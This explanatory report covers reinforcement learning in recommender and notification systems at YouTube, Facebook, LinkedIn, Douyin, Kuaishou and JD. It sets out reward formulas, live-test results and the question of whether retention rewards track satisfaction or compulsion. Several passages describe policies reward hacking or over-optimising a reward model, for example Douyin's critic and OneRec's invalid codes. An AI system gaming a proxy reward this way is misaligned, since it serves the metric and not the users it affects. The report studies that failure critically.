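A page with videos a and b₁ is worth (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 1)/4 = 0.65. A page with b₁ and b₂ is worth (1 + 1)/3 = 0.67. The second page is better because video a, the most attractive, would draw clicks away from more valuable videos. A quick rule that ranks videos by appeal multiplied by value would put video a first and miss the best page. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the best page exactly but takes longer.

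### How SlateQ learns from one visit to the next

Suppose a viewer clicks a video, watches it, and later returns to find a new page A′. SlateQ trains the network to predict this label for the video:

label = r + γ Σ P(j|s′,A′) × Q̄(s′,j)

The first term is the immediate engagement, and the sum is the estimated value of the page at the next visit. In an invented example, a viewer watches for 8 minutes, and the next page has a 50% chance of a click on a video worth 10 minutes, a 30% chance of a click on one worth 20 minutes, and a 20% chance of no click, which counts as zero. If γ is 0.9, the label is 8 + 0.9 × (5 + 6) = 17.9 minutes, whereas a myopic system would train on a label of 8 minutes.

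The label includes the network's own estimates, so each training update could shift the labels too and keep the estimates from settling. The engineers therefore computed labels with a separate copy of the network, which they updated only at intervals.

This update has two versions. Q-learning uses the best page the system could have shown at the next visit, while SARSA uses the page it did show and so estimates a video's value under the existing recommender. YouTube tested SARSA, so its ranker chose videos as if the existing recommender would make every later choice, much as the first-order approximation did for REINFORCE. Each round of serving and retraining can improve the policy by another step.

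### Simulated viewers

Before the live test, Ie and colleagues built a simulator with 20 topics, of which 14 had mostly poor videos and six had mostly good ones. Each viewer started with a budget of 200 units of time, and the session ended when it ran out. Each video used four units, but watching a good one restored some of them. Watching a video also changed the viewer's interest in its topic, usually by strengthening an existing like or dislike. A recommender could therefore lengthen sessions by moving viewers towards the better topics, even if this reduced immediate engagement.

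| Recommender | Engagement per session | Average quality of videos watched |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 159.2 | −0.59 |
| Myopic | 166.3 | −0.54 |
| SlateQ with SARSA and the quick rule | 168.4 | −0.49 |
| SlateQ with Q-learning and exact optimisation | 174.6 | −0.31 |

The version that YouTube tested live, which used SARSA and the quick rule, improved on the myopic recommender by about a quarter as much as the best version did. In a separate run, it scored 170.7, compared with 164.2 for a learner that treated every page as a single action and took about six times as long to train. SlateQ still beat the myopic recommender when simulated viewers scanned the page from top to bottom, which its click model did not assume.

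Steering viewers was harmless in this simulator because of how the researchers designed it. They made satisfaction depend only on video quality and let satisfaction extend the session, so recommending better videos also increased engagement. If they had instead let compulsive but unsatisfying videos extend sessions, the same algorithm would have been rewarded for steering viewers towards those videos.

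### The three-week live test

Ie and colleagues changed one term in the formula that YouTube's ranker used to score videos. They replaced the prediction of immediate engagement with a prediction of long-term value, and kept the other terms and the network's inputs and structure. They scaled down later rewards by elapsed time instead of by number of visits, because people return to the home page at irregular intervals. They also cut off each viewer's record after a fixed number of days.

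For three weeks, a small share of users received the new rankings. Their sessions had a statistically significant increase in engagement time over those of the control group. The researchers plot the gain over the course of the test but do not state its size. The first three positions on the page accounted for about 95% of engagement.

This test measures the value of looking ahead more directly than the REINFORCE tests do, because the rankers in both groups had the same information. The ranker that counted later visits produced more engagement than the one that did not. The result does not show why people stayed longer, and three weeks is too short to tell whether they would later regret it.

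### Work since 2019

Google's researchers kept working on both exploration and long-term value. A 2023 bandit system by Yi and colleagues tried out new videos that sampling from a policy might not have shown. *Δ-OPE* (2024), a paper on comparing policies using logged data, cites two follow-ups to the REINFORCE work by Minmin Chen and colleagues: *User Response Models to Improve a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2021) and *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Recommender Systems* (2022). An actor-critic method trains a second model, the critic, to estimate the long-run reward of a choice, so the policy doesn't have to rely only on the total reward that followed that choice in the log.

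Researchers at the Russian technology company VK and HSE University in Moscow have since tested the weights that YouTube dropped. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* describes a music recommender that trains on whole listening sessions, with a reward that combines likes and the share of each track that the user played. Its weight for each choice includes the ratios for up to nine later choices. The researchers compared different numbers of later choices on Yambda-5B, a public dataset of five billion interactions, using a doubly robust estimate, which combines importance weights with a learned model of user feedback.

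| Ratios in each weight | Estimated reward per session |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6130 |
| 1, as at YouTube | 0.6250 |
| 5 | 0.6292 |
| 10 | 0.6306 |
| 15 | 0.6295 |

About two thirds of the improvement came from the first ratio, so YouTube's shortcut appears to have captured most of the benefit. The estimate fell slightly beyond ten ratios, which the researchers think may reflect added noise. Their method still omits the ratios for earlier choices, which would correct for how often the new policy brings users into each situation.

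All these figures are offline estimates, and the differences between them are small. A second estimator in the study, based on weights alone, gives reason for caution because it put the trained policy's reward at 1.47 per session, although the logged sessions averaged only 0.59. The researchers attribute such gaps to the capping of weights and to errors in estimating the old policy. No listener has received the recommendations in a live test.

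### What is not public about YouTube's system

The published record describes YouTube in 2019. By then, the company had launched policy sampling for all users and made the top-K model the production version of that candidate generator. Ie and colleagues report a test of SlateQ but no full launch. Rawat's March 2026 survey still bases its account of YouTube's recommender on the REINFORCE paper. None of this work establishes whether either system is still in use.

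Even the 2019 papers omit important details. Chen and colleagues do not give the reward formula, so an outsider cannot tell how much a minute of viewing counted relative to a like, or whether a complaint counted at all. They also don't report what share of the videos shown to viewers came from their candidate generator. Ie and colleagues leave out the discount factor and the number of days after which they cut off a viewer's record, which together determine how far ahead the ranker optimized.

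## What happens when the reward is that users come back?

YouTube judged its two RL systems by how much people watched. Other platforms have trained systems on whether people return to the app, and how soon. Many of these systems send notifications, which reach people who are not using the app. A notification can bring someone back today, but too many lead people to turn notifications off, so each decision to send one affects whether the platform can reach that person later. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, instead used the time until a person's next visit to train its video ranking.

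### Facebook's choice to send or drop

Facebook used to filter push notifications with supervised models that predicted how likely a person was to click and how likely the notification was to lead to a meaningful interaction. It combined these predictions into a score. Such a score estimates how people will respond to a notification, but not how much the notification changes what they do. Someone who opens Facebook ten times a day may well click, but would have opened the app anyway.

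Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Horizon*, describe the system that replaced these models for certain types of notification. It is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the Q-value of each action. The state describes the person and the candidate notification, and the two actions are to send it or drop it. The reward has roughly this form:

reward = w₁ × interactions + w₂ × activity on Facebook − c × (1 if sent, 0 if dropped)

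The last term is a penalty that limits the number of notifications. The paper gives no values for the weights. Facebook trained the network on Horizon, which logs the metrics separately and combines them only at training time, so engineers can change the weights and retrain without rebuilding the data.

The system sends a notification if this condition holds:

σ(Q(send) − Q(drop)) ≥ threshold

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when the two Q-values are equal. In a hypothetical example, the only reward is 1 for a visit that day, the penalty for sending is 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5.

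| Person | Chance of a visit if sent | Chance of a visit if dropped | Q(send) − Q(drop) | σ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily user | 92% | 90% | −0.08 | 0.48 | Drop |
| Occasional user | 30% | 10% | +0.10 | 0.52 | Send |

The Q-network compares what happens with and without the notification, so it ranks the person whose behaviour the notification changes more higher. A model that predicted clicks might have ranked the daily user higher instead.

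Facebook adjusted the threshold automatically, using a controller like those that keep heating systems at a set temperature. The controller kept the balance between sending and dropping notifications close to the old system's. Any gain therefore probably came from better choices of whom to notify and when, rather than from sending more notifications.

### Retraining on its own data

Rawat considers Horizon the clearest public account of the infrastructure that a deployed RL system needs. Its production loop has these steps:

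1. The live system makes a decision and logs it, along with the probability of that decision, the other available actions and the resulting metrics. Some rewards take hours or days to arrive.
2. A data pipeline joins consecutive decisions about the same person into records of state, action, reward and next state. The tool described earlier checks whether the problem is sequential.
3. Horizon trains a new model and estimates from the logs how well it would perform.
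4. Engineers release the model to a fraction of users, with some random exploration.
5. The model retrains every day on data from the people who received its decisions, in batches of tens of millions of records.

The first model has to learn from the old system's log. A Q-network can assign unrealistically high values to actions that rarely appear in its data, and nothing in a fixed log corrects the error. Once the model is live, it takes those actions and records the results.

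The live test fits this account. The new system performed about as well as the old one at first, then did better as it retrained. Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions but do not give its size. They attribute the rise to retraining on the model's own data. However, a policy optimized for later activity would take some days to show its full effect even without retraining, which could explain part of the rise. A third group of users with a frozen copy of the first model would have shown how much of the rise came from retraining.

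Facebook also used Horizon for notifications to people who manage pages. Earlier supervised models had increased these people's activity but lowered click rates. The RL model, trained on several weeks of data, improved daily, weekly and monthly metrics without lowering click rates.

Facebook later renamed Horizon ReAgent, and the company, now called Meta, has since moved on to a newer RL library called Pearl.

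### LinkedIn: more visits from fewer notifications

LinkedIn has published more figures. Its first system handled notifications that can wait, such as a colleague's work anniversary. They sit in a queue for each user, and every few hours the system decides whether to send the top one. Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications*, compared an RL policy with LinkedIn's best supervised rule, which sent a notification when:

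[P(visit | send) − P(visit | not send)] / P(visit | not send) > τ

Unlike Facebook's old score, this rule already measured how much a notification changed the chance of a visit, but it counted only the next visit. With τ = 0, it would send a notification whenever doing so made a visit even slightly more likely. The researchers expected this to annoy people and reduce their visits in the long run. With a higher τ, the rule holds some notifications back for a better moment. Each time the model changed, engineers had to spend one to three weeks testing on live users to find a good value for τ.

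The RL policy learned this trade-off from data. Its reward was a visit before the next decision, and it maximised the discounted sum of visits. The researchers trained it on a week of logs in which the old rule made some random choices. They also had to select carefully among trained models. In a simulation, they trained 128 policies on the same data with different settings, and only 38 did better than the policy that generated the data.

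In a one-week live test, the RL policy produced 0.30% more sessions (visits separated by at least 30 minutes of inactivity) while sending 3.49% fewer notifications. Unfollows, where people opt out of a type of notification, fell by 4.37%. Unfollows per notification fell by only about 1%, which is consistent with the researchers' view that the drop came mainly from sending fewer notifications.

A reward that counted only visits therefore led to fewer notifications, but this does not always happen. In *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022) built a policy for LinkedIn's wider stream of notifications, including time-sensitive ones. They warn that a single positive reward gives poor results on safeguards such as volume, and their own reward adds clicks and visits and subtracts a penalty for volume. The results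 may differ because waiting does less harm in the first system, which puts unsent notifications back in the queue. In the wider stream, an unsent time-sensitive notification is lost.

Their method, conservative Q-learning, deals with the unrealistic values that Facebook tried to correct by daily retraining. It adds a penalty to the training loss for each record:

penalty = log Σ exp Q(s,a) − Q(s, logged action)

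Suppose the network assigns a value of 3 to sending and 1 to dropping. If the log contains a send, the penalty is about 0.13. If it contains a drop, the penalty is about 2.13, so training lowers the high value of sending, for which there is no evidence in the log. The policy beat LinkedIn's supervised system in a live test, and LinkedIn deployed it fully.

By 2025 LinkedIn had replaced conservative Q-learning with a decision transformer, which turns RL into a prediction task. In *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers*, Ocejo, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that conservative Q-learning was unstable, and that training on the same data could produce policies that behaved very differently. The decision transformer is trained on people's recent histories and the total reward that followed, and learns to predict which action the system took.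 In use, engineers set a high target total, such as the 70th percentile of what similar situations have produced, and the model outputs the action that usually preceded such a result. The method is simpler to train, but a high total may be due to a person's busy week rather than a well-timed notification.

The model chooses whether to send a push notification, show a badge on the app's icon or do nothing. It is rewarded for predicted clicks and actual visits, and penalized for notification volume. Each live test applied the new policy to 2% of users for a week.

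| Change | Sessions | Notifications sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best decision transformer against conservative Q-learning | +0.72% | −1.68% | No significant change |
| Basic version, with no history | +0.51% | −0.31% | −0.66% |
| Adding targets that depend on the person's situation | No significant change | −1.18% | +0.43% |
| Adding a longer history | +0.21% | −0.19% | No significant change |

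The decision transformer also had more than ten times as many input features as the older policy, whose training had become unstable when those features were added. The test therefore measures the combined benefit of the new method and the extra features. Ocejo and colleagues do not report unfollows or how many people turned notifications off.

All these LinkedIn tests lasted about a week. Yuan and colleagues define the long-term effects of notifications as those that appear after a week or more, and they warn that frequent, intrusive notifications can bring people back at first and drive them away later. They acknowledge that they trained and tested their policy within one week, and that measuring engagement over a year would be costly.

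### Douyin's system sets its own schedule

ByteDance's notification system for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, also decides when to make its next decision. Zhang, Chen and colleagues explain in *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (2026) that checking every user every second would take too much computing power, while checking at long intervals misses good moments to send a notification. The first of the system's three parts predicts how long to wait, up to 24 hours, before considering a user again. When that time comes, the second part decides whether to send a notification, and the first sets another time. The third part is a lightweight filter that blocks low-value requests before they use much computation. Certain events, such as a followed creator starting a live stream, also trigger a decision.

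The total reward for a day is:

R = Σ (r⁺ − λr⁻)

Here r⁺ is 1 when the person becomes active on Douyin and 0 otherwise, and r⁻ measures harm such as turning off notifications. Further visits that day add no reward, so the reward doesn't encourage prompting a person who has already visited. The weight λ sets how much the harm counts. During training, λ takes random values between 0 and 1 and the model receives it as an input, so operators can later change the trade-off without retraining.

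In a live test, users' active days rose by 0.2843%, and the rate at which they turned off push permission fell by 1.9089%. ByteDance has fully deployed the system on Douyin, which has over a billion users according to the paper.

Zhang and colleagues also report that adding a critic to estimate long-run reward could improve performance, but in noisy conditions it made the system prone to reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without achieving what the designers wanted. They therefore used the critic only to decide whether to send a notification, and not to set the schedule. As a further safeguard, fixed rules block notifications for some minutes after the last one and after the person uses the app.

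Kuaishou's *HGenPush* (2026) addresses which video or author a notification should promote. The system's first version raised the number of daily users by 0.126% and time in the app by 0.095% compared with the existing notification system.

### Kuaishou: training the feed on the next visit

A return visit is a natural target for notifications, because their purpose is to bring someone to the app. Using return visits to train a feed is harder, because a person may see dozens of videos before leaving, and nobody can tell which of them, if any, brought the person back the next morning.

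*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes Kuaishou's RLUR method. A session begins when someone opens the app and ends when they leave it. During a session, the app makes a series of requests, each returning six videos.

The RL policy chooses these videos indirectly, by weighting the scores of eight supervised models. The models score every candidate for the responses it is likely to produce: watch time, short views, long views, likes, follows, forwards, comments and visits to the creator's page. At each request, the policy outputs a weight between 0 and 4 for each model. The app multiplies the scores by the weights, adds them up and shows the six videos with the highest totals. Facebook's engineers chose such weights by hand, whereas Kuaishou's policy sets them according to the person's profile, recent behaviour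 and situation.

An invented example with two of the eight scores shows how much the weights matter.

| | Watch-time score | Follow score | Total with weights 3 and 1 | Total with weights 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Video B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

The policy explores by randomly varying the weights, so even while exploring, it shows only videos that the scoring models rate well in some respect.

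### How the return-time reward works

Let Tᵢ be the time between the last request of session i and the first request of the next session. The policy aims to make this sum as small as possible:

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

The discount factor γ is 0.95 and applies once per session. If it applied at every request, the reward would fade within a single visit, falling to 21% of its original value after 30 requests. With per-session discounting, the weight of a return time falls to about half after 14 sessions, which is less than five days for someone who opens the app three times a day.

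Return times are noisy, because people also come back later than usual for reasons unrelated to the videos, such as work or a news event. Cai and colleagues therefore compare each return time with what they would expect for that session. A separate model predicts the probability p that the person will return within a cut-off time, which they set so that 60% of return times fall below it. By Markov's inequality, the expected return time is at least (1 − p) × cut-off. The corrected value is:

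actual return time / [(1 − p) × cut-off], limited to at most 3

Suppose the cut-off is 10 hours and two people each return after 4 hours.

| Person | Chance of returning within 10 hours | Lower bound on expected time | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent user | 80% | 2 hours | 2.0 |
| Occasional user | 20% | 8 hours | 0.5 |

Lower values are better, so the same 4-hour return time counts against the videos shown to the frequent user and in favour of those shown to the occasional one. The limit of 3 keeps extreme cases from dominating training, but it also means that the frequent user in this example gets the same value for returning after 6 hours as for returning after 6 days. The paper does not explain how training treats people who never return and so have no return time, although they provide some of the clearest evidence of dissatisfaction.

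The researchers made several other changes to help the policy learn:

- They trained separate policies for more active and less active users. Active users return much sooner and would otherwise have dominated the training.
- They added a second objective, made up of watch time, interactions and a bonus for unfamiliar situations, because a reward that arrives only after a session ends gives the policy little guidance. In the policy's training, this objective and return time have equal weights of 1.0.
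- They adjusted the training loss to limit the influence of records that differ greatly from what the current policy would do.

RLUR is therefore not a pure test of optimising for return visits, because it also aims at immediate engagement.

### What Kuaishou measured

The researchers first tested RLUR in a simulator built from KuaiRand, a public set of Kuaishou logs. They compared it with TD3, a standard RL algorithm, and the cross-entropy method, which tries many settings of the ranking weights and concentrates on those that do best.

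| Method | Average days until return | Next-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | 2.036 | 58.7% |
| TD3 | 2.009 | 59.2% |
| Return time only, counting just the next return (γ = 0) | 2.001 | 59.6% |
| Return time only, counting later returns too (γ = 0.9) | 1.961 | 60.1% |
| Full RLUR | 1.892 | 61.8% |

Rewarding users' later returns as well as their next one raised retention by half a percentage point. This comparison isolates the effect of a longer horizon, but only for simulated users.

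The live test compared RLUR with the cross-entropy method on randomly assigned users. The gains grew slowly for 80 days and sharply for the next 20, then levelled off.

| Metric | Gain after about 100 days |
|---|---|
| App opens | +0.450% |
| Daily users | +0.2% |
| Next-day retention | +0.053% |
| Seven-day retention | +0.063% |

Cai and colleagues consider a change of 0.01% in retention or 0.1% in daily users statistically significant on a platform of this size, but they give no confidence intervals. They also say that daily users and retention kept rising, but do not explain how this fits with the levelling off. Kuaishou fully launched the system.

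These effects are small for any one person. Someone who opens the app ten times a day would open it one extra time about every three weeks. But a 0.2% gain in daily users gives the company 200,000 more for every 100 million. The simulator had predicted that next-day retention would rise by 3.1 percentage points, more than fifty times the live result.

This test ran for over 100 days, much longer than YouTube's or LinkedIn's, and a three-week test would have missed most of the gain. But the test cannot show how much of the gain came from the return-time reward, because RLUR also adapted its weights to each request and counted immediate engagement. The researchers did not test a version that adapted its weights in the same way but had no return-time reward.

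Later work found similarly small effects on retention. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that an RL system designed to increase the long-run value of viewer-creator relationships raised weekly retention on Kuaishou's video feed by 0.021% and watch time by 0.131%. On a live-streaming feed, where the aim was revenue, it raised total revenue by 38.64%. Pinterest used a simpler signal, whether people return to content they have saved. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a 0.1% increase in active users in a test with 24 million people.

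### Does coming back mean being satisfied?

Cai and colleagues describe retention as the ultimate goal of recommendation because it "reflects user satisfaction". They cite earlier papers for this claim and do not test it. Their live metrics were app opens, daily users and retention, which do not show whether users welcomed the extra visits.

There are good reasons to expect some connection between how often people return to an app and how well it serves them. People can leave an app they dislike and easily install a competing one. They also decide whether to return after seeing what the app offered, so while a misleading headline can win a click, a feed full of them should eventually lose readers. Results from the notification systems provide some support. LinkedIn's policy increased visits while reducing notifications and unfollows, and Douyin's increased active days while fewer people turned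 notifications off.

But people also return out of habit or compulsion. Someone may open an app in every idle moment, regret it, and do it again an hour later. Others come back because their friends are there. Return visits can also understate a site's value. A person who finds a job through LinkedIn may visit less often because the site worked. And people who turn off notifications are objecting to interruptions, so the platform can learn little from this about whether they value the time they spend in the app.

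RLUR's reward is more exposed to this problem than retention itself. Suppose one person watches for an hour every evening and another opens the app ten times a day for six minutes each. Both return every day, so both count as retained, but the first person's return time is about 23 hours and the second's is a few hours at most. The correction for expected return times removes this difference, but the reward still favors a policy that turns the evening viewer into a frequent checker. In the live test, the percentage gain in app opens was more than eight times the gain in next-day retention. More frequent visits could mean that people liked the videos more or that they had formed a stronger habit. Douyin's reward counts at most one return a day, so it encourages repeated checking much less.

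A randomised test of a retention-trained system would help answer the question if it measured something besides visits. A longer test would not settle it by itself, because over a year dissatisfied people have more time to leave, but habits also have more time to form.

| What to measure | If the extra visits reflect satisfaction | If they reflect habit or compulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people say their time was well spent | Ratings rise along with visits | Ratings stay flat or fall |
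| Whether people visited when they meant to | More visits are intended | More visits are unintended |
| Use of time limits and similar controls | No increase | Increase |
| When the extra visits happen | Often on days when people would otherwise have stayed away | Mostly as brief checks on days when they would have visited anyway |
| Visits after a break of several weeks | Return to the earlier level | Stay lower, because the habit has weakened |

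None of these measures is decisive alone, and a pattern across several would be more convincing. People who enjoy an app may still set a time limit, for example, and a survey inside the app misses everyone who has left. The survey would have to reach people outside the app, including those who stopped using it, and ask the same questions in both groups.

Platforms already collect some of this information. The live test of the questionnaire-trained video ranker described earlier measured both watch time and reported satisfaction. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), from Pinterest, mentions work on ranking models that use survey answers about whether people intend to return. These answers are a useful addition to data on return visits because people may come back out of habit without having meant to.

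The results would also need to be broken down by how heavily people use the app, since an average could combine many people who are slightly more satisfied with a few who are losing control of their time. That minority matters to regulators and courts that deal with addictive design. Kuaishou already separates more and less active users to train two policies, so it could report visits and survey answers for each group.

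## How is reinforcement learning used in recommenders and products that generate their output?

The systems described so far choose among existing options, such as which article or video to show or whether to send a notification. Kuaishou and the Chinese retailer JD.com now also run recommenders that generate a short code for each item they recommend, much as a language model generates text. Engineers can therefore train them with RL methods developed for language models. Meta, the chatbot company Chai and OpenAI have applied related methods to products that write text for people to read. Many of these systems use a reward model, which predicts how people would respond, to compute the reward. A policy can then get a high reward either because people would like its output or because the reward model's prediction is too high.

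### How a model writes out a recommendation

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Kuaishou has billions of videos, far too many to give each one its own token. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company instead gives each video a code of three tokens, known as a semantic ID. A vision-language model turns the video's caption, speech, cover image and sampled frames into lists of numbers, and further training brings together videos that appeal to the same people. The coding then takes three steps:

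1. An algorithm sorts all the videos into clusters. The number of the cluster nearest to a video becomes its first token.
2. The algorithm subtracts the centre of that cluster from the video's numbers and clusters the remainders. This gives the second token.
3. It subtracts and clusters once more to get the third.

The first token is a coarse description of the video, and the later ones refine it. Similar videos share their early tokens, so the recommender can apply what it has learned about old videos to a new one.

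To make a recommendation, the model reads a person's history x and generates the tokens in order. The probability of a video is the product of three probabilities:

π(video | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | x, s₁) × P(s₃ | x, s₁, s₂)

If the three parts of a video's code have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the video has a probability of 3%. Beam search keeps the most probable partial codes at each step and ends with a list of complete codes, which the app converts back into videos. Kuaishou's list has 512 codes. The model does the work of both the candidate generator and the ranker, and Kuaishou reports that it costs 10.6% as much to run as the old pipeline.

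Some codes match no video. With 8,192 clusters at each step, one of the sizes Kuaishou tested, there are about 550 billion possible codes for a catalogue of billions of videos. The app has to discard any invalid code the model generates.

Engineers first train the model to predict the codes of videos that appeared in people's feeds. Because the old recommender chose those videos, the model learns to imitate it. Kuaishou added RL so that the model could find better videos than the old recommender would have shown.

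### How GRPO works

The usual RL method for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each person, the policy generates several items and a reward model scores them. GRPO then compares each score with the average for the group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes items with a positive advantage more probable and items with a negative one less probable. Suppose the policy generates four videos for one person:

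| Video | Score from the reward model | Difference from the mean (0.5) | Advantage | Effect on the video's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.4 | +1.57 | Large increase |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | No direct change |
| C | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.39 | Small decrease |
| D | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.18 | Large decrease |

The standard deviation here is about 0.255. If every score were a tenth as large, the advantages would be the same, so they show which of the four videos scored best but not whether any of them was good.

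A clipping rule limits the size of each update:

objective = average of min( w × A, clip(w, 1−ε, 1+ε) × A )

Here A is the advantage and w is the importance weight (new probability over old). If ε is 0.2, this batch stops pushing video A's probability up once it has risen by 20%. The rule sets no limit for a below-average video whose probability has gone up, and the resulting updates can be large enough to ruin training. Kuaishou's version therefore adds a cap for that case.

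If all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. This happens often when the reward is 1 for the item a person chose and 0 for anything else. In *ReCast*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied one such set-up built on OpenOneRec, a generative recommendation pipeline, and found that about 85% of the groups still contained no correct item after 20,000 training steps. A reward model avoids the problem by giving every item a graded score, but the scores for items the person has never seen can't be checked against logs.

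Companies call this reinforcement learning, but it optimizes over a shorter horizon than YouTube's systems did. The policy chooses three tokens in a row, which together form the code for one item, and the reward is the predicted response to that item. By the standard Rawat applied to InstructGPT, this is a single-step bandit, so it lacks the direct incentive for user tampering (changing users to earn more reward later) that a longer horizon would create.

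### Kuaishou's OneRec

Kuaishou first tested a generative recommender on 1% of its main traffic. According to *OneRec* (2025), total watch time rose by 1.21% compared with the existing multi-stage system, and by 1.68% after further training on preferences. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) explains that this training used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. A reward model ranked the outputs in each pair.

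By June 2025 the company had switched to a variant of GRPO and was using OneRec for about 25% of requests in its two main apps, Kuaishou and Kuaishou Lite. The reward had three parts:

- The preference score comes from a neural network that predicts clicks, likes, comments, viewing and other responses, and combines them into one number for each person.
- The format reward encourages valid codes.
- A third part serves the company's other aims. OneRec had increased the share of videos from content farms, for example, so engineers lowered the reward for those videos whenever they exceeded a set share.

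The RL step used a random 1% of users and generated a group of 512 videos for each. The reward model scored the videos, so no one had to watch them.

The preference score replaced simpler rewards that had worked less well. In one series of live tests, engineers rewarded the model only for the predicted chance that a person would view a video. When the model generated 32 candidates, RL increased its gain in watch time over the old recommender from 1.62% to 3.17%, but widened its shortfall in videos viewed from 4.18% to 9.87%. With 512 candidates, RL slightly reduced that shortfall. Under the preference score, RL raised both watch time and the number of videos viewed, and time in the app rose by 0.26% on Kuaishou and 0.22% on Kuaishou Lite.

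The main live test ran for a week on 5% of traffic. It compared the old system with two versions of OneRec. One version showed what the RL-trained model generated, and the other also used the reward model to pick the best of the generated videos. These are the results for the main app:

| Version | Time in app | Videos viewed | Likes | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-trained model alone | +0.01% | +1.98% | −2.00% | −1.56% |
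| With the reward model choosing | +0.54% | +2.52% | +2.43% | +5.27% |

By itself, the RL-trained model only matched the old system on time spent in the app. Almost all of the gain came from selection by the reward model at serving time, which involves no RL. Kuaishou treats a 0.1% change in time spent in the app as statistically significant.

### Replacing the reward model with real responses

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), published two months later, identifies two weaknesses of relying on a reward model. Generating and scoring extra videos takes a lot of computation, and the reward model's biases can lead to reward hacking. By then, OneRec was serving a quarter of requests, so Kuaishou had enough real user responses to train on them directly.

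The new reward compares how long a person played a video with how long they played earlier videos of similar length, so thirty seconds may rank high for a one-minute video but low for a ten-minute one. Views in the top quarter of a training batch receive +1, videos the person marked as disliked receive −1, and training ignores everything else.

The results depended on the source of the training data. When the policy learned only from videos that the old pipeline had shown, watch time on Kuaishou rose by 1.05% but comments fell by 4.98%. When the training data included OneRec's own recommendations, watch time rose by 0.65% and comments rose by 6.39%.

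Kuaishou then compared the two kinds of reward in live use:

| Reward | Time in app | Likes | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | +0.269% | +6.55% | +15.47% |
| Real responses | +0.299% | +2.44% | +0.94% |
| Both | +0.283% | +7.01% | +8.76% |

Training on real user responses did not clearly work better than training on the reward model. The difference in time spent in the app was well below what Kuaishou considers significant, and training on the reward model led to far more comments, which count toward that model's score but not toward the new reward. The engineers write that rewards based on user feedback avoid reward hacking. Such rewards do remove one source of error, because the policy no longer gets a high reward when the reward model predicts wrongly. But playing time is still a proxy, so a video that people watch to the end and regret gets the full reward.

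The full second version, which also had a new, more efficient architecture, raised time spent in the app by 0.467% on Kuaishou and 0.741% on Kuaishou Lite compared with the first.

*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of Kuaishou's system that generates candidates for several objectives at once, with a fixed quota for each. Only the part that aims at watch time uses RL, while the parts for sharing and for new videos learn by supervised training on selected examples. In a live test, time in the app rose by 0.37% and the number of users retained after seven days rose by 0.19%. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) covers a related model that increased revenue in a ten-day test in part of Kuaishou's local-services section.

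Another Kuaishou method leaves the trained model alone and applies the reward while the model is generating. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, adjust the probability P of each possible token j by its estimated reward R:

Q(j) ∝ P(j) × exp( R(j) / β )

Suppose one token has a probability of 80% and a reward of 0, and another has a probability of 20% and a reward of 1. With β = 2, the second token's probability rises to 29%, and with β = 0.5, it rises to 65%. A smaller β therefore gives reward more weight relative to the person's predicted taste. Operators can change β, or switch the objective from clicks to paid gifts, without retraining the generator. Yang and colleagues state that Kuaishou has deployed the method.

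### Why a higher score can mean a worse recommendation

A reward model overrates some items, and a policy trained to maximise its scores will find them. Suppose good videos score 0.7, but the reward model gives 0.9 to one poor video in every hundred. A random group of four videos has about a 4% chance of containing an overrated one, while a group of 512 has a chance above 99%. GRPO then makes the overrated video more probable, so it appears more often in later groups. Training on the score improves the recommendations up to a point, after which they get worse while the score keeps rising, an effect researchers call reward-model over-optimisation.

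Kuaishou's engineers compared training on samples from the original model with training on samples from the constantly updated policy. The second method raised the predicted chance of viewing by 5.6%, but both methods increased time in the app by nearly the same amount over the old recommender (1.51% and 1.56%). The engineers attributed this to a poorly defined reward and "slight reward hacking".

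RL also made OneRec worse at generating valid codes. Afterward, fewer than half of the codes it generated matched a real video. The engineers attribute this to negative advantages. When training lowers the probability of one code, most of that probability moves to the code that was already most probable, and many other valid codes end up no more probable than invalid ones. Rewarding valid codes fixed the problem when the reward applied to five codes picked at random from each group. Overall validity reached 95%, and watch time rose by 0.30%. When the reward applied only to the five most probable codes, those soon became 100% valid, but validity across the whole group rose and then fell.

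### JD's GenRec

*GenRec* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that generates product codes for the home page of JD's shopping app. The reward is a predicted preference score multiplied by a relevance gate, which sets the reward of irrelevant products to zero. The final training method, GRPO-SR, adds a supervised term that keeps the policy close to what shoppers clicked and bought.

The researchers tested several versions on logged data. The hit rate here is for lists of 50 suggestions.

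| Training | Reward score of top suggestion | Hit rate | Invalid codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.103 | 71.9% | 4.96% |
| GRPO | 0.118 | 72.5% | 6.03% |
| GRPO-SR | 0.121 | 74.4% | 2.68% |
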